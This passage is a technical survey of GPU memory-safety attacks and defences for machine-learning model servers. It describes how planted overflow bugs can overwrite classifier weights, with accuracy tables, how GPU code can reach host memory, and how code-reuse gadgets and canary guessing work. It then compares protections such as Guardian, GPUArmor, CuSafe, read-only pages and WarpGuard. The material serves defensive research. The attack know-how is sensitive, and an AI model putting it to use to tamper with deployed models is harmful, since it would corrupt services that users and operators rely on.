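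The problem with address randomisation is particularly relevant to cloud providers, which often use NVIDIA's virtual GPU technology to divide one GPU among several virtual machines. Randomisation had no effect in that setup, even when it was switched on. An attacker could therefore study one GPU and find the same code at the same addresses on another of the same generation, if both used the same CUDA software.

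### What changed weights do to a classifier

Guo and colleagues found no exploitable bug in the frameworks, so they planted one for their experiments on models. The results therefore show what such a bug would allow, but not that PyTorch had one.

The attack targeted an image classifier in a virtual machine on a cloud system with a server-grade GPU. The planted bug was a missing size check in a matrix multiplication that prepares images for the model, and a remote user could trigger it with an oversized image. In one version, the image carried the attacker's own code, which set weights to a large value. In the other, the attacker reused a fragment of driver code and could choose which weights to overwrite but not the new value.

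Both versions changed only the first layer of each model. The table gives the accuracy afterwards for different shares of that layer's weights.

| Model | Before | 10% changed, chosen value | 100% changed, chosen value | 10% changed, uncontrolled value | 100% changed, uncontrolled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 10.00% |
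| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 65.33% |
| ViT | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 88.54% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy for ResNet-18 and VGG-19, which had 10 possible labels, and 0.1% for the other two models, which had 1,000. Replacing a tenth of the first layer with a chosen value was already enough to reduce ResNet-18 and ViT (a vision transformer) to the accuracy of random guessing.

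The first layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 9,408 of the model's roughly 25.6 million weights, so a tenth of that layer is fewer than a thousand weights. The oversized image in the running example would overwrite about 300 times as many, although they might not be in the first layer.

The uncontrolled attack did less damage mainly by luck, because the driver fragment happened to write small numbers and most weights are already small. Even so, once the attack had changed the whole first layer, the two smaller-scale classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, were at or near random guessing. Guo and colleagues describe accuracy in this attack as largely unaffected, which fits ViT but not these two.

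Damage on this scale is easy to detect if the operator regularly sends the server a few images with known labels. A more careful attacker might change fewer weights so that the model mislabels only one kind of image. These experiments do not measure how hard that would be through a memory error, but the attack with injected code gives the attacker the necessary control over individual weights.

### From the GPU back to the host

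In these attacks, the corruption stays in GPU memory. Roh and colleagues extended it to host memory with a technique they call GHost-Attack, which they reported to NVIDIA in June 2025. The technique relies on a feature that lets GPU code reach all of a process's host memory through ordinary pointers. Recent NVIDIA drivers enable this feature by default on supported Linux systems, so the attack also affects programs that were not written to use the feature.

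The attacker needs either a GPU kernel with a memory error that a crafted input can trigger, or permission to run their own kernel. They must then work out the layout of host memory, which the operating system randomises. NVIDIA's runtime library, which every CUDA program on the host uses, stores information about this layout where GPU code can find it. With that information, the kernel can overwrite a value that determines where the host program jumps next. Roh and colleagues demonstrated the attack on PyTorch and on the Chrome process that works with the GPU.

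In a model server, a bug in GPU code can therefore threaten seemingly well-separated host data, such as a copy of the weights in host memory or the pointer the server uses to find them. Control-flow integrity on the host might catch a diverted jump, but not a GPU write that only alters weights. Roh and colleagues also built a defence, SHELL, which limits the host memory that GPU code can reach.

### How likely a usable bug is

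Host software clearly has exploitable bugs. The vLLM and Triton flaws were in software that companies run in production, and people could reach them over a network without an account. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds write in Triton that a participant demonstrated at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Combined with other flaws, it let an attacker run code with full administrator rights. Large servers constantly gain new features, and a change in one project can remove a check that another depends on, as happened with vLLM.

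The evidence for GPU code is more limited. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study of 175 common GPU programs from 16 benchmark suites, which found 13 buffer overflows in seven of the programs (4%). Some of the overflows closely resembled the planted bug. But benchmarks are written to measure speed, and their developers have little reason to defend them against hostile input. The silent out-of-bounds writes that GPU-Fuzz found in PyTorch in 2026 are better evidence, because people use PyTorch to run models.

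Browsers and drivers have memory bugs too. In 2022, researchers found an overflow in Chrome's code for transferring data between CPU and GPU memory that could let a malicious web page escape the browser's sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* describes an attack that exploited memory errors in NVIDIA's driver after corrupting GPU memory by other means.

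None of these studies has demonstrated the complete attack on a GPU, in which a remote user sends an ordinary request that triggers a naturally occurring bug in a kernel and changes the weights. Each step has been shown separately. For the whole attack to work, the bug must write to memory rather than only read or crash, a request must be able to trigger it, and the write must reach the weights or something that leads to them. Many real bugs don't meet all three conditions. Of the 55 memory faults that Christou and colleagues could analyse, only five involved a write that an attacker could potentially use, and those five also required control over an operation's arguments.

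An attacker who wants to alter a model on a GPU would therefore probably do better to attack the host software and use its normal access to the GPU. This suggests that defenders should start by sandboxing image decoders and file parsers, where people have repeatedly found bugs. Protection inside GPU kernels guards against attacks that are plausible but have been documented less often.

The lack of known attacks on weights is only modest evidence that none has happened. Altered weights are hard to notice from outside, and few operators are likely to compare the weights in memory with the original file. Attackers who gain control of a server may also prefer to steal data or models because theft is more obviously profitable.

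### Removing the bugs instead

Another approach is to eliminate memory errors from the software. Languages such as Rust check array accesses by default and stop the program when one goes out of bounds. Rewriting a model-file parser in such a language is realistic, since parsing is a small part of the program's work and slowing it slightly hardly matters. Doing so would turn most of the llama.cpp overflows into error messages or crashes. Other problems would remain, such as files that make the program use up all its memory.

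Screening inputs is simpler but less complete. Stevens and colleagues collected 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, then tried loading each one with a second image library first. That library rejected all but seven. This filter is useful against accidental or crude attacks, but an attacker who knows about it can look for images that both libraries accept.

Machine-checked proofs give a stronger guarantee than testing or filtering because they can cover every input within their stated limits. For example, a proof might show that a model-file parser cannot make a memory error on any input up to a set size. The main obstacle is the amount of expert work required. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years, though AI models can now write some proofs of this kind.

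Such a proof can be useful for model parsers even if it only covers inputs up to a certain size. The wraparound bugs in llama.cpp come from files that declare enormous arrays without containing them, so a fairly small file could trigger one. A proof that covered all small files could have exposed the 2025 bug and the places its fix missed. But it would have to cover the code that the server actually runs, including any threads that work on the same data.

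GPU kernels are harder to fix this way. Checking every memory access could make hand-written kernels much slower. NVIDIA also supplies some of the most important kernels without source code, in libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN. An operator cannot rewrite those kernels in a safer language and would find it very hard to prove them correct, but can still try to limit the memory they write to.

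## Limiting memory writes on GPUs: address fencing, bounds checks and read-only pages

A GPU kernel can normally write to any address in its context. Guardian, a GPU-sharing system by Pavlidakis and colleagues, applies software fault isolation to GPU code. It gives each customer one sandbox and restricts the customer's kernels to that part of the memory, even when the kernels come from closed-source libraries.

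### Guardian

Many programs keep only part of a GPU busy, so cloud providers want to run several at once. Programs with separate contexts have to take turns, so Guardian runs them in one context and uses its own checks to isolate them.

It divides the GPU's memory into partitions, one per program. Each partition is a continuous range whose size is a power of two, and each program has to state at startup how much memory it needs.

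Guardian also rewrites the GPU code in advance. A tool extracts the PTX from the program and from the CUDA libraries it uses, then puts an AND and an OR in front of every load and store, the same masking that Wahbe and colleagues used on CPUs in 1993. Each kernel takes the mask and the partition's base address as two extra arguments when it starts, so one rewritten copy works for every partition. Closed-source libraries such as cuBLAS include PTX, so Guardian can rewrite them too. In PyTorch, it rewrote about 28,000 kernels containing 2.1 million loads and 860,000 stores.

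Programs also lose direct access to the GPU. A substitute for NVIDIA's runtime and driver libraries passes each request to a trusted process, the only one with a GPU context. This process allocates memory, launches only rewritten kernels, and checks that every copy stays inside the caller's partition, because masks inside a kernel do not affect copies that the host requests. NVIDIA's libraries rely on undocumented functions, which made the substitute harder to build. Pavlidakis and colleagues had to rewrite more than 90 of these functions that PyTorch and Caffe use, and a new CUDA release could require more rewriting.

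On Caffe and PyTorch, Guardian added between 4% and 12% to the running time of unprotected CUDA, and 9% on average. Much of this came from passing requests to the trusted process. The masks and copy checks alone added 2.9% on small Caffe networks and 7.6% on the PyTorch ones. Pavlidakis and colleagues also tried two other ways to keep addresses inside a partition:

| Method | Extra cycles per access | Running time (unprotected CUDA = 1) |
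|---|---|---|
| AND and OR | 8 | 1.09 |
| Remainder after division | 28 | 1.29 |
| Comparison and branch | 80 | 1.7 |

The comparison is slow because of its branch, but it detects the bad access, so Guardian offers it for debugging.

Masking silently wraps a bad address around to one inside the program's own partition. This protects other customers but can put the program's own data at greater risk. If a server keeps a 14-gigabyte model in a 16-gigabyte partition, weights occupy seven eighths of the addresses, so a stray write that would otherwise have hit another customer's data will probably damage the server's own model.

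Guardian does not stop overflows inside one program, because it does not track individual buffers. Even if the image server has its own partition, an oversized image can still overflow into the weights. Pavlidakis and colleagues also leave unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share, to future work.

A variant of the method could protect the weights by restricting only writes. Guardian has no such mode, but nothing in its method seems to rule one out. The server would keep its weights in a separate partition. The rewritten kernels could read from anywhere but write only to the partitions for images and intermediate results. The trusted process would also have to refuse copies into the weights' partition, except when the server loads a model. Stores make up 29% of the loads and stores that Guardian rewrote in PyTorch, so most memory accesses would need no mask.

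### MPS, MIG and confidential computing

MPS, one of NVIDIA's two systems for sharing a GPU, lets several programs run at once. On Volta and later GPUs, each program has its own address space, so one customer's kernel cannot write to another's weights. However, the programs share some of the GPU's scheduling and storage resources and can fail together. When Pavlidakis and colleagues made one program access an illegal address, the MPS server and all the other programs stopped too. A malicious customer could therefore use an illegal access to shut down another customer's model, but not to alter it.

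MIG divides some high-end GPUs into parts that are isolated in hardware, and an error in one part does not affect the rest. The parts come only in fixed sizes. According to Pavlidakis and colleagues, changing the division requires resetting the whole GPU, which takes hundreds of milliseconds.

| Sharing method | Programs run at once | Can one customer alter another's weights? | Can one customer's bad access stop the others? | Memory division |
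|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | no | no | no | flexible |
| One context, no checks | yes | yes | yes | flexible |
| MPS, Volta and later | yes | no | yes | flexible |
| MIG | yes | no | no | fixed sizes |
| Guardian | yes | no | no | powers of two |

Guardian was 4.84% slower than MPS on mixes of two to six programs. It was faster than having the programs take turns on the GPU, though the paper gives the average gain as 37% in one place and 23% in another. With four programs, Guardian's own overhead was 176 megabytes of GPU memory, compared with 734 for MPS.

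These methods only separate one program from another, so they do not help an operator who runs a single model on its own GPU.

Confidential computing has the same limitation. It encrypts a program's data and isolates the hardware the program uses, which protects it from the machine's owner and from other software on the host, including the operating system. Using it on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, for example, prevents a cloud provider from reading or changing the weights from outside. But the image server is itself the protected program, and it has to accept images from strangers. If one of its kernels writes past the end of an image buffer, the hardware treats this as a normal write by trusted code. Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2026) also point out in *GPUArmor* that attackers can exploit memory errors even in such protected environments.

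### Checking each buffer

To stop an image from overflowing into the weights, a check has to know where the image buffer ends. Suppose the buffer starts at address *B* and holds 393,216 bytes, as in the earlier example. When the preparation kernel writes *s* bytes at address *a* through a pointer to this buffer, the check requires

$$B \le a \qquad\text{and}\qquad a + s \le B + 393{,}216.$$

All writes within the buffer succeed, but the first write beyond it fails, even though the memory there is valid and belongs to the same program. The weights therefore stay intact.

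The check must keep track of the fact that the pointer came from the image buffer. NVIDIA's debugging tool, memcheck, only tests whether an address belongs to some buffer in use. In an example from NVIDIA, a program writes past the end of one array into another that happens to be next to it in memory, and memcheck reports no errors. Singh and colleagues found that memcheck detected only 18 of 144 deliberate memory errors. It detected an overflow that crossed a gap of freed memory, but usually not one that went straight into a neighbouring buffer.

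Checks inside kernels do not cover copies from the host. If the server uses the driver to copy 1,572,864 bytes into the 393,216-byte buffer, no kernel runs, so no kernel check applies. A wrapper around the copy function would have to compare the length of the copy with the size of the destination. One comparison per copy adds almost no overhead, and an operator could add the wrapper without any of the systems below.

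Those systems differ mainly in how they find a buffer's limits from a pointer. *cuCatch* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2023) does this entirely in software, on ordinary GPUs. The compiler traces each address in a function back to the pointer it came from, usually one of the kernel's arguments. The compiled code looks up the limits of that pointer's buffer once, when the function starts, and checks later accesses against them. An address calculated from the image pointer is therefore checked against the image's limits, even if it points into the weights. The lookup table takes four bytes for every 32 bytes of memory, or 1.75 gigabytes for a 14-gigabyte model.

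GPUShield (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a checking circuit to the GPU. It stores a buffer number in the unused upper bits of each pointer, and the circuit uses this number to look up the buffer's limits in a table made when the kernel starts. Current systems with 57-bit addresses leave only seven bits free, enough for 128 buffers, and five of the 28 workloads in the GPUArmor study had more. This is probably less of a problem for inference, because each kernel has its own table and a kernel that computes one layer needs only a few buffers. More seriously, the table doesn't change while the kernel runs, so GPUShield cannot detect the use of freed memory.

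*Let-Me-In* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2025) avoids the limit on the number of buffers by storing each buffer's size in the pointer itself. Every buffer must occupy a power-of-two number of bytes, so a nine-megabyte buffer takes up 16 megabytes. The method also needs new hardware.

GPUArmor, from the NVIDIA researchers who made cuCatch, combines the compiler's tracing with new hardware:

1. When a program allocates a buffer, the runtime library records its start and size and gives it a random tag. It puts the same tag in the unused upper bits of the pointer.
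2. When a kernel starts to use the buffer, a new instruction finds this record.
3. Before each access, another new instruction checks the address against the limits and compares the tags. If either check fails, the GPU raises an error.
4. When the program frees the buffer, the library changes the tag in the record, so old pointers stop working.

Each of the GPU's processing units has a small cache that holds the records for the buffers in use. Eight entries are usually enough, because none of the 28 workloads used eight or more buffers at once, although some had over a thousand allocated. When the compiler cannot trace a pointer to its source, GPUArmor relies on the tag alone. With 126 usable tags, a stray pointer has about a 0.8% chance of matching the wrong buffer.

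The first version of *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) reported an average overhead of 2.3%, but the 2026 journal version gives 8%. The reported overhead of cuCatch also rose between the two versions, from 29% to nearly 36%, which suggests that the method of measurement changed more than the design. The 8% is the safer number to use because the 2025 baseline already contained the new safety instructions, treated as doing nothing, so the 2.3% left out the overhead of having them in the program.

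Both figures come from a simulated GPU, because no existing GPU has the new instructions. The 28 workloads are kernels from scientific computing, 5G decoding and graphics, and none involve machine learning. In 2025, Ibn Ziad and colleagues also tested a simpler variant that needs no recompilation on a wider set of programs, including matrix multiplication and a recommendation model. Its average overhead was 6%, or under 4% with a 16-entry cache.

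The best evidence for actual models comes from *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that works on existing GPUs. The tool combines tags in pointers with limits stored alongside each buffer. It slowed 44 programs, including the language models LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, by 13% on average while using 0.3% more memory. According to the project's website, *CuSafe*, the slowdown for LLaMA3-8B is under 15% and the tool is open source.

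CuSafe had the best coverage of any such tool in tests on 33 faulty programs. Singh and colleagues consider those tests too few and too narrow, and their own larger collection has so far been used to test only NVIDIA's debugging tools.

| System | Runs on current GPUs? | Average extra running time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuCatch | yes | nearly 36% | 12.5% |
| GPUShield | no | 2% or less | two numbers per buffer |
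| Let-Me-In | no | 2% or less | padding to a power of two |
| GPUArmor | no | 8% | two numbers per buffer |
| CuSafe | yes | 13% | 0.3% |

Each system's overhead is relative to unprotected programs, but the systems were tested on different sets of programs. The cuCatch and GPUArmor figures are the easiest to compare because they come from the same 2026 study.

### What can defeat a buffer check

Machine learning frameworks create a problem for all these methods. PyTorch and TensorFlow often request a large block of GPU memory and divide it up themselves, because allocating each small buffer through the driver is slow. A checker that records only the original request treats the whole block as one buffer. If the image and some of the weights are in the same block, the overflow passes the check.

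Ibn Ziad and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2025 and suggested connecting the checker to the framework's own allocation functions so it records every piece. An operator could also have the server request memory for the weights separately, which would at least put a boundary between the weights and everything else. None of the hardware systems that Ibn Ziad and colleagues compared can detect an overflow from one field of a structure into another.

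A faster but weaker option is to put canaries around every buffer and check them from time to time. Guo and colleagues describe three tools that do this with little overhead. An image that overflows its buffer byte by byte would destroy the canary before reaching the weights, so the tool would detect the overflow at its next check, but by then the weights have changed and the server may already have given wrong answers. The tools can't detect a write that jumps over the canary.

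Another approach is to prove before the program runs that a kernel cannot go out of bounds, so that its memory accesses need no checks. *KernelArmor* (2026) uses AI agents to prove this for existing CUDA kernels. Each proof depends on a contract, a set of conditions that the calling program must meet. For the image server, the contract might require the image buffer to be at least as long as the length passed to the kernel. The host could check this once per launch instead of once per access. If the host passes the wrong length without checking, the proof guarantees nothing.

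*KernelArmor* also describes related work in which AI agents wrote verified GPU programs for all 100 first-level tasks in KernelBench, a collection of GPU programming problems. This makes proofs much more realistic for kernels whose source is available.

### Estimating the cost

The cost of adding instructions to GPU code depends first on how often the code uses memory. In the 28 GPUArmor workloads, about 6% of executed instructions accessed global memory. If each of them needs an AND and an OR, the increase in the number of instructions is

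$$0.06 \times 2 = 0.12,$$

or 12%. Some accesses add an offset to an address, and Guardian then needs up to four extra instructions, so the increase could reach 24% if every access were of this kind. If the masks covered only stores, and stores made up 29% of accesses as in PyTorch's code, it would be about 3.5%.

This is only a rough guide, because the 6% does not come from machine learning. Matrix multiplication kernels often load a block of numbers into fast on-chip memory and reuse it many times, so their share may be lower. Also, the two masking instructions operate on 64-bit addresses, while GPU registers hold 32 bits, so the number of machine instructions can differ from the number in PTX.

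Masking can increase running time by a smaller percentage than it increases the instruction count because GPUs spend much of their time waiting for memory. On the GPUs that Pavlidakis and colleagues discuss, a load from global memory takes 220 to 350 cycles and the two masks take eight, which adds about 3% to the time for one load. While one warp waits, the GPU can also run instructions from another, which is called latency hiding, so the masks may use time that would otherwise have been idle. Language models that generate text for a few users at a time are often limited by how fast the GPU can read their weights, so it should have plenty of idle time to run the masks.

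The benefit is smaller when the data is already in the fastest cache. A load from there takes 28 cycles, so eight more cycles add 29%. Pavlidakis and colleagues measured about 890,000 kernel runs in a small image classifier where 37% of accesses hit this cache, and found an average overhead of 3.2% per kernel.

Checks can also increase running time by more than they increase the instruction count, mainly because they can use extra registers. Each processing unit on an A100 has 65,536 registers, which its threads share. At 32 registers per thread, it can hold its maximum of 2,048 threads. If a check raises this to 40, each quarter of the unit, which has its own share of the registers, can hold only 12 warps of 32 threads. The whole unit can then hold 1,536 threads, so fewer warps are available to work while others wait. If a kernel runs out of registers, it has to keep some values in much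 slower memory.

With Guardian, 71% of kernels needed no extra registers after compiler optimisation. cuCatch needs extra registers for its lookups and limits, and Ibn Ziad and colleagues attribute its high overhead partly to this. In one scientific program, GPUArmor reduced register demand by a factor of 1.7 compared with cuCatch.

For a model server, the slowdown of about 3% to 15% measured on real machine learning programs is more useful than the 12% estimate. That range covers both Guardian's masks and CuSafe's checks on individual buffers. An operator should still measure the slowdown on its own model, because a kernel that already uses most of its registers could slow down much more.

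### Read-only pages on the GPU

The hardware can block writes without any added instructions. NVIDIA's GPU page tables contain a read-only bit, which the driver leaves off. Guo and colleagues turned it on for a page while a CUDA program was running, and the GPU blocked all changes to that page. They recommend using the bit to protect code. Since a server doesn't change its model's weights during inference, the bit could protect them too.

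The GPU already looks up the page table on the way to memory, so checking a read-only bit there should not slow down reads. Nobody has published a measurement for a whole model, but the overhead would probably be far lower than that of any method that adds instructions. Read-only pages would also protect the weights from closed-source kernels.

Freezing a model this way would require several changes:

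- The driver would have to set the bit once the server has loaded the weights, and clear it when the server replaces them. With two-megabyte pages, a 14-gigabyte model has about 6,700 entries to change.
- The weights would need pages of their own. A framework that mixes weights with intermediate results in one block would have to separate them.
- No other address could lead to the same memory with writing allowed.
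- An attacker who controls the host program must not be able to have the bit cleared. A separate trusted process, like the one in Guardian, could handle these requests.

An operator would also need to confirm that the read-only bit blocks both writes from kernels and copies requested by the host. If it blocks only kernel writes, an attacker who controls the host program could still copy new weights over the old ones.

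Read-only pages would protect the weights even if the framework's memory management hides the boundaries between buffers, as long as the weights have their own pages. Read-only pages would not protect an image waiting in memory, because it shares its pages with data that changes constantly. CuSafe or a similar tool would protect the image better.

### Keeping GPU code out of host memory

Page tables can also control what GPU code may reach on the host. SHELL, the defence that Roh and colleagues built against their own GPU-to-host attack, works on systems where GPU code can use ordinary host pointers. When a kernel accesses a host page that is not yet in GPU memory, the GPU raises a page fault and the driver moves the page there. The driver normally does this for any page of the host program, but with SHELL it moves only pages that the program meant to share.

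To identify the memory intended for sharing, SHELL's compiler traces the arguments passed to each kernel back to where the program allocated the memory. It relies only on host code, so a malicious kernel cannot mark more memory as shared. The driver moves memory in 64-kilobyte blocks, and one block could contain both shared and private data, so SHELL puts shared data in separate blocks.

SHELL stopped all of the researchers' attacks on host memory. It added 0.9% to the running time of a climate-data program from NVIDIA. Handling a single page fault took 12.1% longer, but page faults were a small part of the program's work. The climate-data program was the only full application tested, partly because few programs use the feature yet.

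The protection covers only the host. In the PyTorch test, the attacker's code still ran on the GPU and could have changed anything there, including weights. SHELL also records only the location of shared memory and doesn't mark any of it read-only. If a server keeps its weights in host memory and passes a kernel a pointer to them, the kernel can write to them.

SHELL requires a modified driver and a recompiled host program. If a server copies its model to the GPU in the traditional way, its GPU code does not need access to ordinary host memory, so the operator could disable that access instead. Roh and colleagues mention this alternative but prefer SHELL because it keeps the access, which is convenient for programmers.

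### Writes through a valid pointer

Bounds checks cannot catch a component misusing a legitimate pointer to the weights. If a faulty custom operation receives the weights as an input and mistakenly writes its result over them, every address is within the limits and every tag matches. On a CPU, data-flow integrity could detect this.

There seems to be no data-flow integrity system for GPUs. In their 2026 survey of related work, Singh and colleagues list canaries, bounds tracking, pointer metadata and several other kinds of GPU memory protection, but no system that records which instruction last wrote a value. None of the ten systems that Ibn Ziad and colleagues compared in 2026 records this either.

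The idea would be hard to transfer to GPUs. Thousands of threads write at the same time, and each would have to update both the value and the record of its writer. If two threads wrote to the same place at once, the value could come from one and the record from the other. Running a model would also require reading the records from memory, as it does on a CPU.

A full data-flow integrity system may be unnecessary for weights during inference, because read-only pages would block every write after loading. It would be more useful for activations and attention caches, which many kernels legitimately change.

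## Checking control flow inside GPU programs

Address fencing, bounds checks and read-only pages are meant to prevent bad writes. If a bad write still changes an address that a kernel is about to jump to, checking the jump itself could stop the attack. Researchers proposed such checks for CPU programs in 2005, but GPU programs appear to have had none until 2026, when two unrelated systems, both called WarpGuard, came out a month apart.

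Two systems presented in 2026 are both called WarpGuard. The first, presented in June by Santos-Grueiro (2026), enforces a policy by checking jumps in GPU code as they happen and stopping the kernel if one is wrong. The second, presented in July by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, lets the program run, records its path and sends the record to a separate verifier to report policy violations.

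### How much reusable code a GPU holds

Checks on jumps are worth their overhead only if an attacker gains something by redirecting GPU code. Roels and colleagues studied this question for a host program that repeatedly receives an input, runs a kernel on it and returns the output, much as an inference server does. The attack takes place entirely on the GPU, so it does not require errors in the host code.

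Only 64 of the 278 usable fragments in the library code that every CUDA program loads were distinct. Other libraries contain more, although earlier work found none in NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN. Roels and colleagues also counted fragments that do not fetch their own return address from the stack. An attacker can use these only in combination with a fragment that does. The counts were 34 in cuBLAS, 1,197 in cuDNN, 8,317 in PyTorch and 9,295 in TensorFlow, with many duplicates. TensorFlow also had 606 fragments that work on their own.

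An attacker still faces obstacles. The fragments change with the version of CUDA, so the attacker has to know which version the victim uses. About a third of the fragments also contain an instruction that makes a thread wait for others in its warp, so the kernel is likely to hang if the attack diverts only some of the threads.

The existing protections add little security. NVIDIA's compiler leaves out the stack canary when a function has no buffer larger than 40 bytes. When a canary is present, an attacker who can overwrite single bytes needs at most 1,792 guesses to find its value. Contrary to earlier findings, address randomisation moves GPU code, but it moves all the code by the same amount, so the distances between fragments stay the same. Roels and colleagues concluded that researchers should test control-flow integrity and shadow stacks on GPUs.

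### Why CPU methods do not carry over

Compilers that add CFI to CPU programs usually work from source code. GPU kernels often come only as machine code (SASS). Even when the source is available, the translation into SASS changes which calls and returns exist, so a policy written for the source or for PTX can describe jumps that the GPU never makes.

Working on SASS is hard because NVIDIA documents little of it. Wan, Tan and Tian consider this a significant barrier to auditing and hardening GPU programs. They built NVLift, a tool that translates SASS into LLVM's intermediate language. To do so, they had to work out what the instructions mean from earlier reverse engineering and from watching programs run in a debugger.

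Many calls also disappear during compilation. If the image server's preparation kernel calls a small function to scale each pixel, the compiler will often inline the function, which means copying its instructions into the kernel. This leaves no call or return to check. Among 125 classifications of compiled GPU code, Santos-Grueiro found 86 with no jump that CFI would need to check.

Even if a return remains in the program, an attacker may be unable to change its address. GPU return instructions take their destination from a register, and a buffer overflow changes memory, not registers. The return is exposed only if the kernel saves the address to local memory, the attacker's write can reach that location, and the kernel then loads the changed value and returns to it. Counting all the returns in a program therefore overstates how many an attacker could exploit.

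Divergence causes a different problem because a single return instruction serves all 32 threads of a warp, even though the threads may hold different return addresses and some may be inactive when it runs. A check for the whole warp could miss one corrupted thread, and including the inactive threads could raise false alarms.

Machine learning kernels may have especially few returns. In Santos-Grueiro's main test set, 934 of the 1,343 returns came from a single library in NVIDIA's toolkit. A separate set of 53 kernels from Triton, a GPU kernel compiler unrelated to NVIDIA's inference server of the same name, had none. Guo and colleagues similarly found that NVIDIA's mathematics libraries almost never put a return address on the stack.

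### Blocking bad jumps: Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard

When a program loads its GPU code, Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard disassembles the SASS and finds every instruction that affects where execution goes next. Branches with a fixed destination need no check. WarpGuard adds a check to a return or an indirect jump if it can work out which destinations are legitimate. If it can't, it marks the instruction as unsupported instead of allowing any destination, and the operator can refuse to run the program.

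The tool classified 51,621 sites in 77 compiled GPU binaries. Of these, 1,343 were returns and 160 were indirect calls or jumps, together about 3%. Only 31 of the binaries contained a site that the tool could protect.

A shadow stack would be the obvious way to protect returns, but it needs memory that ordinary writes cannot reach, and GPU code can write to nearly all the memory in its context. Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard keeps its records in ordinary GPU memory and makes them hard to forge. On each protected call, it stores the expected return address along with a short code:

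$$\text{code} = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{return address},\ \text{call site},\ \text{depth},\ \text{thread})$$

Here *k* is a secret key, and depth is the number of calls the thread has not yet finished. MAC is a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without the key. Before the return, the system verifies the MAC and compares the address in the record with the one the thread is about to use.

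An attacker who changes only the return address fails the comparison, and one who also changes the record to match fails the code check. Santos-Grueiro also tested a copy of the address without a code, and changing both values defeated it. Including the depth and the thread prevents an attacker from reusing a valid record from elsewhere in the program. Some versions also include a number for the current kernel launch, so records from earlier launches stop working.

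Each indirect call or jump has its own set of permitted targets, as in the fine-grained policy that separated the image server's decoders from its weight loader. The check blocks every other target, but it cannot determine which permitted target is the correct one.

The tool recovered 154 such target sets from the binaries and marked 15 entries as unsupported. The sets are small, with a median of one target and a maximum of ten, but 45 entries allow more than one target. This leaves 94 alternatives that an attacker could select without triggering the check. CPU versions of CFI have the same weakness, which control-flow bending exploits.

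When a check fails, the kernel stops before it makes the jump. The corrupting write has already happened by then and may have damaged other data. Santos-Grueiro therefore advises operators to discard the kernel's output and reset or isolate its GPU context. After a reset, a model server has to load the weights again, which removes any damage to them.

### How well the blocking works

Santos-Grueiro built 77 test cases (the match with the 77 binaries is a coincidence). Each attack on a protected site ran once without protection, where it succeeded; once in a record-only mode, where the system logged the violation; and once with enforcement on, where the kernel stopped before the bad jump. The attacks included an adapted version of the return-address attack by Guo and colleagues, and one in which a single thread of a warp had a corrupted address. Twenty sets of harmless runs with active checks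 gave correct results and no false alarms.

Some real GPU programs contain function pointers that an attacker might want to change. For example, two quantum computing simulators from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory copy such pointers to the GPU. When Santos-Grueiro corrupted one of these pointers, the unprotected versions of the simulators ran the wrong function and the protected versions stopped.

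These corruptions were all deliberate, however. A search of third-party binaries found places where a return address passes through writable memory, but it did not confirm any case in which an attacker could reach the address and divert the program. The tests are good evidence that the checks work at protected sites, but they provide little information about how often a real GPU program needs them.

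The slowdown is a serious obstacle. The main version uses NVBit, a tool that inserts calls to extra code into SASS as a program runs. On workloads of at least 50 milliseconds, it added between 799.7% and 927.6% to the running time, so protected programs took nine to ten times as long as unprotected ones. Almost all of this came from how NVBit inserts code. Once that was in place, storing the records, computing the codes and stopping on violations each added less than 1.3%.

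A version with less overhead edits the SASS before the program loads it, which avoids the calls that NVBit inserts. Each edit has to match the exact bytes of code that someone has reviewed, and so far the edits work on only one GPU generation. In 59 binaries chosen from real CUDA software, this version accepted 374 sites, which were spread across 17 of the binaries, and rejected the rest.

No useful overhead figure exists yet for the version that edits the code without NVBit. Two very short test programs ran 99 times slower under NVBit, but their edited versions ran faster than the originals. Santos-Grueiro treats this only as a sign that NVBit's overhead is gone, since adding checks should not speed a program up. The checks themselves add little overhead, which suggests that a mature version could be fast, but nobody has measured one on a model.

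The guarantee also depends on things that current GPUs do not protect well:

- The key must stay secret. An attacker who can read it can forge records, and Santos-Grueiro notes that current GPUs have no hardware-protected place for this software to keep it. The security argument covers bugs that read GPU memory only as long as they do not expose the key.
- The code must stay unchanged, because the system does not check fixed branches. In *GPUBreach* (2026), researchers changed a single branch in cuBLAS and lowered accuracy across machine learning models.
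- The host program and the driver must be trustworthy. An attacker who controls the host can simply launch a different kernel.

### Recording the path: NVIDIA's WarpGuard

NVIDIA's WarpGuard also deals with attacks that begin on the host. It uses control-flow attestation, in which the device running a program records its execution path and a verifier compares that path with the program's control-flow graph. The verifier may be a remote computer or a protected part of the same device. The verifier starts each session with a fresh challenge so that an attacker cannot reuse a recording of an earlier valid run.

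Attestation detects forbidden jumps but does not block them. If the verifier finds one, it raises an alarm, and another system decides how to respond. Lindenmeier and colleagues envision a robot whose safety monitor can stop the motors before a wrong decision causes harm. A model server could similarly hold back each answer until the verifier has approved the run, which would add some delay.

The usual difficulty is the size of the recorded execution paths. *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) explains that their size has limited existing methods to small programs, even on the simple microcontrollers many of them were designed for. The problem would be far worse on a GPU with thousands of threads if each thread recorded its own path.

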